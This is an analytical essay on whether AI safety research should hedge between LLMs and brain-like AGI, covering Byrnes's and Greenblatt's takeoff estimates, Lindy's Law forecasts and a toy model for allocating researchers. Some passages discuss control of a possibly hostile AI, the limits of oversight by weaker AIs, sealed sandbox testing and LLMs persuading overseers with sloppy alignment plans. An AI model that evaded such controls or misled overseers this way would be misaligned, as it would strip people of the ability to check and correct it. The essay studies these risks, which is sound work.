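Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, is more hopeful about existing methods. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, he wrote that RLHF, interpretability and control seem to him to transfer straightforwardly to other kinds of machine learning. He also expects developers to use LLMs as components of any new system. He didn't argue for this in detail, and some methods probably transfer better than others.

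RLHF seems the least likely to transfer, for the reasons Byrnes gives, unless the new system contains an LLM that supplies much of its behavior.

Byrnes supports *interpretability*, research on what goes on inside a trained network, as one component of a plan, but warns against relying on it. Researchers might eventually understand any one item in a brain-like AGI's model of the world, but the model would contain millions of items, which would keep changing as the AGI learned. A company could keep pausing its AGI to inspect them, but a competitor that never paused would get ahead.

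Byrnes is more doubtful about *oversight by weaker AIs*, in which a trusted AI checks the work of a stronger one. Nobody knows how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy. And if the stronger AI has spent six months planning a company, a supervisor can't judge a single decision without knowing what led up to it, so checking 0.1% of the decisions is hardly easier than redoing the whole project. Tests of what an AI can do are also limited, because an AGI that fails a test today might work out the answer next week.

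*Control* means limiting the damage an AI can do even if it is hostile. Byrnes expects most such proposals to fail for lack of time, but he wants people to prepare "sandbox test protocols", ways to test an AI while it is sealed off from the outside world. These look the most likely to transfer to AGI that is not a language model, because a sealed environment doesn't depend on how the AI inside learns, although a stronger AI would need a stronger seal.

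AI might also help with the research. Byrnes thinks that by the time a brain-like AGI could contribute to alignment, inventing superintelligence would be easier for it. In 2025 he still expected LLMs to remain ordinary productivity tools. That now looks like an underestimate, since Shapira, a software engineer, would rather use a coding agent than hire a person. Byrnes could still doubt that LLMs will come up with the new concepts he thinks alignment needs.

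### How much warning there would be

If a new kind of AI took decades to go from useful to dangerous, researchers could wait for it to appear and then study it. Byrnes expects nothing like that. In *Foom & Doom 1* he gave four estimates, all of them guesses:

- *Computing power:* training a human-level AGI that runs at human speed will take roughly one consumer gaming GPU (a graphics chip). In practice he expects researchers to use about ten data-center chips, which would still be cheap and nearly impossible to track.
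- *Research:* 0 to 30 person-years of work will separate a system that is clearly relevant to AGI from superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on LLMs, has millions of person-years for the same gap.
- *Calendar time:* the same step will take 0 to 2 years. At the low end, one training run might go all the way.
- *Arrival:* superintelligence will probably come in 5 to 25 years, "but who knows really".

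The estimates for research and calendar time depend on a comparison with the game-playing system AlphaZero. An LLM gains much human knowledge early by imitation, and is useful long before it can work without people. AlphaZero had nothing to imitate, so getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human then took very little. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI will follow the same pattern, because whatever lets it reach human understanding will also take it further. Developers could then add more artificial neurons, run it faster and make copies.

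LLMs make the warning even shorter, because nobody will pay much attention to a new kind of AI until it does something LLMs can't, and LLMs can do a great deal. Byrnes thinks that shortly before superintelligence, the new kind of AI will likely be where probabilistic programming is today, with some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses but ignored by most people. Talking to Shapira, he compared LLMs to airplanes and the next paradigm to rockets. A new heat tile for rockets doesn't improve airplanes, and people may similarly dismiss important progress because it doesn't improve LLMs.

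If Byrnes is right, safety researchers can't wait until the new paradigm looks important, because two years is very little time to solve a problem he has already worked on for many. He also doesn't think anyone could gain much more time. He expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to afford the training, and thinks even a secretive developer with a big lead could slow things down by months at most.

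### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt thinks this is much too sudden. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, he argued that before anyone has an efficient version of the new paradigm, someone will have a worse version that needs far more computing power. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone with a much larger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He also doubts that a simple idea must be quick to develop, since modern LLMs took years of research even though a 30-page guide could explain their core.

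He also objects to the AlphaZero comparison. Chess and Go programs took many years to go from the level of weak human players to beyond the best, and before AlphaZero, some that used imitation and human rules of thumb came fairly close to the best players. He thinks developers could likewise mix imitation into a brain-like system and get useful results earlier.

He put numbers on the gap in standard deviations, a measure of spread (about 2% of people are more than two above the average). He took a skilled human to be 2 above the median and a strongly superhuman system to be 7.5 above it. For AlphaZero, he estimated that each tenfold increase in computing power was worth 2 to 4, so crossing the gap would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much. For AI that matches top humans in general he expects less, about 1.2 per tenfold increase:

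(7.5 − 2) / 1.2 ≈ 4.6 tenfold increases, or about 40,000 times as much computing power.

How long that takes depends on how much computing power the first human-level system needs. If it really needs only one gaming GPU, 40,000 times as much is a large data center, which AI companies already have. If it needs the largest data center in the world, somebody has to build many more chips or find much better algorithms. So the figure supports a slow takeoff (the passage from AI that seems unimportant or merely useful to superintelligence) only if Greenblatt is also right that the first version will need a lot of computing power. He can also imagine each tenfold increase being worth 4 to 6 by then. At that rate, crossing the gap would take only about 8 to 24 times as much, and he thinks AI might cross the human range in months or even weeks.

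Greenblatt thinks there is about a 3% chance that a small team will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, using computing power equal to fewer than 32 H100s (a data-center chip), before any better-resourced group has powerful AI. This estimate is conditional on other groups not deliberately holding back. Byrnes predicts a much broader event, since he allows up to two years. Greenblatt's own guess for takeoff is about six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade, which overlaps with Byrnes's range. They disagree more about what people will see beforehand. Byrnes expects them to see almost nothing, whereas Greenblatt expects large, expensive systems that are already changing the economy.

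Byrnes accepts that weaker versions will come first, but thinks they will be too weak for anyone to care about until the work is almost done. To illustrate the problem with imitation, he imagines a woman with a module in her brain that makes her repeat whatever she has heard others say in the same situation. He thinks she would learn less, because she would no longer stop and say "huh?" when something made no sense. He concludes that a hybrid would be no better than an LLM. His estimate covers only what happens after a system does impressive things that LLMs can't.

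Greenblatt replied that what matters is whether developers can find any way to use imitation data, even if the brain's algorithm can't use it directly. That seems right, because Byrnes's thought experiment rules out only one crude way of combining imitation data with that algorithm, and engineers would have good reason to try others.

Another commenter argued that the brain might contain about 20 separate innovations, each of which must have been useful by itself because evolution improves things in small steps. Researchers might find a few, get a mediocre AGI, and then need years to find the rest. Byrnes answered that a system missing an essential part won't be impressive, and that LLM researchers already know about many of the other parts. A third commenter pointed out that people copying the brain needn't follow evolution's order, just as if you copy a modern steam engine piece by piece,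 it may not run until you add the last piece.

The objection shows that useful intermediate steps probably exist, but people outside the field might not notice them. In evolution, each step only had to improve on the previous animal, whereas a new kind of AI has to outperform LLMs before the public notices it. Safety researchers could take less capable systems seriously. For example, a system that learned new skills as flexibly as a rat would be no use to most businesses, but it would be a serious warning to anyone who shared Byrnes's theory.

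### When a new paradigm might arrive

Byrnes's 5 to 25 years is mostly a hunch. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander gets a more definite estimate from Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer arrived nine years ago, so he expects to wait about nine more years for an advance of the same size. If the last such advance came t₀ years ago, the chance of waiting more than t years is:

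t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the last new paradigm came nine years ago, the chance that the next one takes more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance of one within three years is 25%. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 16 years ago, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

The formula assumes that we are at a random point in the gap between two advances and know nothing else about how long the gap will be. Its result depends on which past advance you choose. It also assumes that the next advance of that size will be enough for AGI. If AGI needs two more, the wait could be much longer.

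Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter, because AI has many more researchers than it used to and AIs will increasingly help them. He adds that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT was spent scaling up, which companies have already done. But he says companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving, which could lengthen the wait.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* gave a different reason to expect progress soon. Training with as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, cost about $200,000 in 2025. The commenter expected it to cost about $30,000 in 2030, which would let many more people afford experiments at that scale. The commenter still put the chance of AGI within a decade at only about 20% if progress on current AI stalls.

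## Should safety research be spread across kinds of AI?

In *My AGI safety research* (December 2025), Byrnes gives what he calls a diplomatic and an undiplomatic answer to people who ask why he doesn't work on LLMs. The diplomatic answer is that AGI doesn't exist yet, so nobody knows for sure what kind of algorithm it will use, and different safety researchers should prepare for different kinds. The undiplomatic answer is that he guesses LLMs will fall short of AGI.

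Only the diplomatic answer supports *paradigm hedging*, which means dividing safety research among several kinds of AI. Anyone who was certain of the undiplomatic one would have no reason to hedge, and would want everybody to stop working on LLMs. Byrnes doesn't want that. In a talk in 2025 he said that people should be working on all the plausible scenarios, "much more than is currently the case". His argument goes roughly like this:

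1. Nobody knows what kind of algorithm AGI will use.
2. Something like the brain's algorithm is at least plausible, because brains already do what AGI would do.
3. Far fewer people are preparing for brain-like AGI than for LLMs.
4. Useful work on it can start now, because researchers can study brains.

Byrnes asks for little agreement on the second step. In a comment thread, he guessed that many alignment researchers see a more than 10% chance that humans will invent AGI that doesn't involve LLMs, and he thought 10% was enough to make the scenario worth thinking through. That seems right, but it leaves open how many people should work on it.

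The fourth step is the shakiest. Byrnes argued in the talk that building brain-like AGI takes much less than a full understanding of the brain, in reply to the many people who think the brain is hopelessly complicated. Plenty of programmers can train a neural network to recognize a fish, though nobody can explain step by step how the trained network does it. AGI developers could also leave out the chemistry inside neurons and some whole brain regions. As an example, Byrnes showed a picture of a man who has no cerebellum and holds down a job.

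But this is a reason to think that people can learn how brain-like AGI would work, not that they can make it safe. Byrnes says his neuroscience research in 2024 felt like "zipping down a street", while trying to apply it to alignment in 2025 felt like wading through waist-deep mud. Neuroscientists can draw on many existing experiments and know that their questions have answers, but people trying to align an AI that nobody has built have neither advantage.

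### Where the researchers are

The best available headcount is in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to November 2025. It estimates that brain-like AGI safety has 1 to 5 full-time equivalents, with Byrnes the only researcher named and the Astera Institute the only funder listed. Even this estimate may be too high, because one of the papers listed under that heading is about controlling LLM agents. The estimate is 20 to 70 for the safety of RL agents and more than 500 "in some sense" for "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's training and outputs until it behaves better.

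These numbers are rough, since Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, the categories overlap, and there is no overall figure for LLMs. But imprecise counting can't explain a gap of at least a hundredfold between two of the categories.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes wrote that "probably >95%" of people in AI alignment, safety and governance think of LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. This figure is his impression of their beliefs and doesn't measure what they work on. Ryan Greenblatt, whom one might expect to hold that view, replied that he didn't feel strongly that LLMs would get to superintelligence, and that not much of his thinking depended on it.

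Safety research can become concentrated on one kind of AI without anyone deciding that it should. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* was surprised that the post seemed so novel, since many of its points were old. The reader explained that everyone had been focusing so intensely on danger from LLMs that "I forgot to think about the case of non-LLM AGI". This is only one person's account, but it is a more ordinary explanation than the two Byrnes gave in 2023 for the gap between what researchers say and what they do.

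### How much hedging?

A toy model helps here. Suppose there are two scenarios, one in which the AI that matters is an LLM and one in which it isn't. Suppose also that doubling the number of people preparing for a scenario always helps by the same amount, so that going from 5 people to 10 is worth as much as going from 500 to 1,000. Economists would call this logarithmic returns. The total value of the research is then

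V = p₁k₁ ln(x₁) + p₂k₂ ln(x₂), where x₁ + x₂ = 1.

Each scenario should get a share of the researchers proportional to its probability times the *leverage* of work on it, meaning how much good doubling that work would do if the scenario came true. If p is a scenario's probability, k its leverage, and x its share of the researchers, then p₁k₁/x₁ = p₂k₂/x₂ at the best split, because moving one more person either way gains nothing.

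Greenblatt's probabilities are useful because he isn't an LLM skeptic. In 2025 he put about 65% on LLMs being the key paradigm for AGI, or at least for fully automating AI research, if AGI comes before 2035. He could imagine revising that figure, but not above 90% or below 30%. He put about 30% on superintelligence being "made basically by scaling LLMs", and said he was even more confused about that estimate.

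Suppose 95% of safety researchers work on LLMs and 5% on everything else, a ratio of 19 to 1. This split is hypothetical, since nobody has measured the real one. If the chance that AGI will be an LLM is 65%, the odds favor LLMs by only about 1.9 to 1 (0.65/0.35). To justify the 19-to-1 split, work on LLMs would need about 10 times as much leverage as work on other kinds of AI (19/1.9).

| Probability that it's an LLM | Best split if leverage is equal | Extra leverage LLM work needs to justify 95 to 5 |
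|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 to 10 | about 2 times |
| 65% | 65 to 35 | about 10 times |
| 30% | 30 to 70 | about 44 times |

Someone who is 90% confident that AGI will be a language model need not worry much that safety research focuses mostly on LLMs, but at 65% confidence they would need a good reason to think that work on LLMs is ten times as useful as work on other kinds of AI.

The model leaves out a lot. "Not an LLM" covers many kinds of AI, including kinds nobody has thought of, so brain-like AGI accounts for only part of the 35%. Some research helps in both scenarios, and the more of it there is, the less the split matters. The logarithm also makes it infinitely bad to leave any scenario with no researchers, which is unrealistic. In reality, a problem might need a team of some minimum size before it yields anything, so a field spread across twenty scenarios could fail at all of them.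 The model is useful for working out what someone who defends the current split has to believe, but not for deciding what to fund.

### Is work on LLMs ten times as useful?

The usual reason for focusing safety research on LLMs is urgency: they are already here and improving quickly, and researchers could switch to the next paradigm when it arrives. This argument would be strong if the next paradigm were several decades away, but Scott Alexander's rule of thumb in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a 25% chance of a sufficiently big advance within three to five years, which he points out is about how long people who expect AGI from LLMs think they have. Switching later also fails if the new paradigm gives as little warning as Byrnes expects. Some research takes years, and a hundred people starting the week after a breakthrough couldn't simply do it in parallel.

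LLM researchers can also experiment on the systems they are worried about, which is a real advantage. The mud Byrnes describes is what working without it feels like, though he doesn't lack it entirely. He thinks the alignment problem for brain-like AGI is somewhat more like the one for the RL agents that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than the one for LLMs, and people can experiment on those agents.

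Paul Christiano made an early version of the case for working on familiar kinds of AI in 2016, before LLMs took off. He argued that developers might build AGI from techniques much like the ones they already had, without learning anything deep about intelligence. Researchers already knew roughly what such "prosaic" AGI would look like, so he thought they had no excuse for waiting. His argument needed the scenario only to be plausible and possible to work on. Byrnes's argument has the same form, though people sometimes treat the two positions as opposites. LLMs have since made Christiano's scenario much more plausible and drawn many more researchers to it.

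Greenblatt raises a different objection, that safety research may be less divided by kind of AI than it appears. He says most of his own work makes no strong assumptions about the paradigm, except that AIs are trainable and that takeoff is relatively slow. If a lot of safety research is like that, researchers are already hedging across kinds of AI, though they don't describe it that way.

Some safety research is surely flexible enough to apply to other kinds of AI, though Byrnes doesn't expect a slow takeoff, and methods differ a good deal in how well they would transfer. Iterative alignment, the biggest category, looks less flexible. Arb Research's summary of the reasoning behind it begins "LLMs don't seem very dangerous and might scale to AGI". Byrnes finds the LLM alignment literature mostly inapplicable to what he worries about, but he also says he only skims it, so he may be missing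 things that would help him.

Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes who spent 23 years in a lab that built neural network models of the brain, thinks the distinction between LLMs and brain-like AGI is too sharp. He sees a 50% to 90% chance that the first AI capable of taking over will be an advanced LLM with some human abilities added: lasting memory, a sense of when it might be wrong, and the ability to manage its own plans. He calls this "loosely brainlike". Companies have strong incentives to add these abilities, and he expects them to align the result much as they align LLMs now. This worries him because a system that remembers and keeps learning may not keep the goals it started with.

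Herd admits that his 2023 forecasts were largely wrong about how fast and in what order this would happen. If he is right about the outcome, LLMs are more likely to be the AI that matters, but research on brain-like AGI also becomes more useful, because Herd thinks much of Byrnes's analysis applies to LLMs that get more RL and direct their own learning. Some of the research done to hedge against a different kind of AI would therefore help with LLMs too.

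Urgency and experiments could easily make work on LLMs two or three times as useful. It is hard to get from there to ten.

### If LLMs invent the next paradigm

Another objection to spreading safety research across kinds of AI is that, even if superintelligence needs a new paradigm, LLMs might be what discovers it. The most important thing may then be to have trustworthy LLMs at that point, because they could also work on making the new paradigm safe.

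Greenblatt's two numbers show how much depends on this. He didn't combine them himself, but read together they leave roughly three cases:

- *30%:* LLMs go all the way to superintelligence.
- *35%:* LLMs get as far as AGI or automated AI research, and superintelligence comes from something else.
- *35%:* something else gets to AGI first.

If trustworthy LLMs could make the new paradigm safe, the middle case counts in favor of working on LLMs, and the odds favor that work 65 to 35. If they couldn't, somebody has to work on the new paradigm directly, and the odds become 30 to 70. The answer changes the required leverage from about 10 to about 44, more than any other objection does. If trustworthy LLMs could make the new paradigm safe, LLM work could also have more leverage, because one success would help with two kinds of AI.

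Byrnes has two replies in *Foom & Doom 1*, one of which is that it won't happen. He expects LLMs to remain ordinary research tools, like Google, and in 2026 he added that they would always be worse than humans at inventing a new AI paradigm. He may be right about paradigms, but the comparison with Google is out of date, since a search engine doesn't come up with ideas. Levent Alpöge, who proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, says that one of the important ideas came from Claude.

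A commenter on another of his posts described a more modest scenario that is harder to dismiss. An LLM might be clunky and unsuitable for many purposes, yet just good enough to develop a better architecture within another year or two. The commenter claimed only that nobody could rule this out in advance. Byrnes declined to argue about it, saying that the question of whether LLMs will become AGI takes over too many conversations.

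He also replies that he isn't sure he cares. He says plenty of people are already working on the world before the paradigm shift ("Good luck to them"), and he wants to talk about the world after it. This is reasonable for the technical problem he is working on, since a reward function is good or bad regardless of who invented the algorithm around it. But it doesn't answer the objection. If LLMs can invent a new kind of AI, they might also be able to write its reward function, in which case ten years of human work on it now would save them very little time.

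A better answer is that somebody has to check the LLMs' work. Byrnes observes that people are often impressed by incorrect alignment ideas. Herd worries that LLMs could, without scheming, write an elaborate but sloppy plan for aligning their successors and convince everyone that it would work. He thinks this is especially relevant if brain-like AGI overtakes LLMs. A company given such a plan would want people who had already spent years learning why the obvious ideas fail. It would also want the LLMs to have good literature to read.

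This restores part of the case for hedging. It justifies having some people who understand the problem well, and they would be much less than 35% of the field. How many more people should work on it depends on how much one trusts LLMs to do original conceptual research and to do it honestly.

### The risk of speeding it up

So far this has assumed that research on brain-like AGI can only help. It could also bring brain-like AGI closer.

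Safety research on brain-like AGI could help people build it. If Byrnes is right that they could do so without understanding most of the brain, a clear explanation of the part that matters might be just what developers need. He compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety and doesn't have to like earthquakes, but studying earthquakes doesn't cause them. Herd took the risk of helping developers seriously enough to leave his theory of how the brain produces chains of thought unpublished, though he now thinks publishing it wouldn't have made much difference.

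The risk that safety research helps people build AGI depends on the topic. Byrnes mostly works on social instincts and reward functions, which he locates outside the cortex, and he thinks the algorithm still missing for AGI is in the cortex. Someone could understand how compassion works without knowing how to build an AI that can run a company. His work still overlaps somewhat with research on that algorithm, because explaining how a reward shapes an AI's desires requires some account of how the AI learns.

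A foundation that announced a program for "safety beyond LLMs" could end up paying to develop the kind of AI it was worried about. Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of who is trying to build something more powerful than LLMs describes the work in terms that sound like safety, such as "controllability" and "robustness". He thinks they are sincere but mistaken. The program would attract proposals from all of them, but in the model their work would have negative leverage, and the right share for it would be zero.

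### Choosing a problem

Byrnes proposes that different people prepare for different scenarios. A field can put 65% of its people on one scenario and 35% on another, but a person who splits their own work this way usually does both badly. Someone who thinks AGI will probably be an LLM can therefore still sensibly work on brain-like AGI, or the reverse.

What matters for one person is the value of one *more* person, which in the model is pk/n, where n is the number already there. Put 65% on LLMs and, purely for illustration, 10% on brain-like AGI, with equal leverage. Take 500 people for LLMs, which is too low because it counts only iterative alignment, and 5 for brain-like AGI:

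(0.10/5) / (0.65/500) ≈ 15

The sixth person on brain-like AGI would then do about 15 times as much good as the 501st on LLMs. If 50 people joined Byrnes, that ratio would fall to about 1.4, and at around 77 people the advantage would disappear. On these numbers, it makes sense to add dozens of researchers to brain-like AGI, but not to move half the field there.

Personal fit can easily outweigh a factor of 15. Someone who is good at running experiments on LLMs but has no patience for neuroscience might produce nothing in Byrnes's area, which has few researchers, few funders and no working system to test ideas on. Someone who already knows the neuroscience and can tolerate a few years without clear progress is much harder to replace. People in between could consider working on the safety of RL agents. That field has a few dozen researchers and systems they can test today, and Byrnes expects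 the AI he fears to be more like those systems than like a chatbot.
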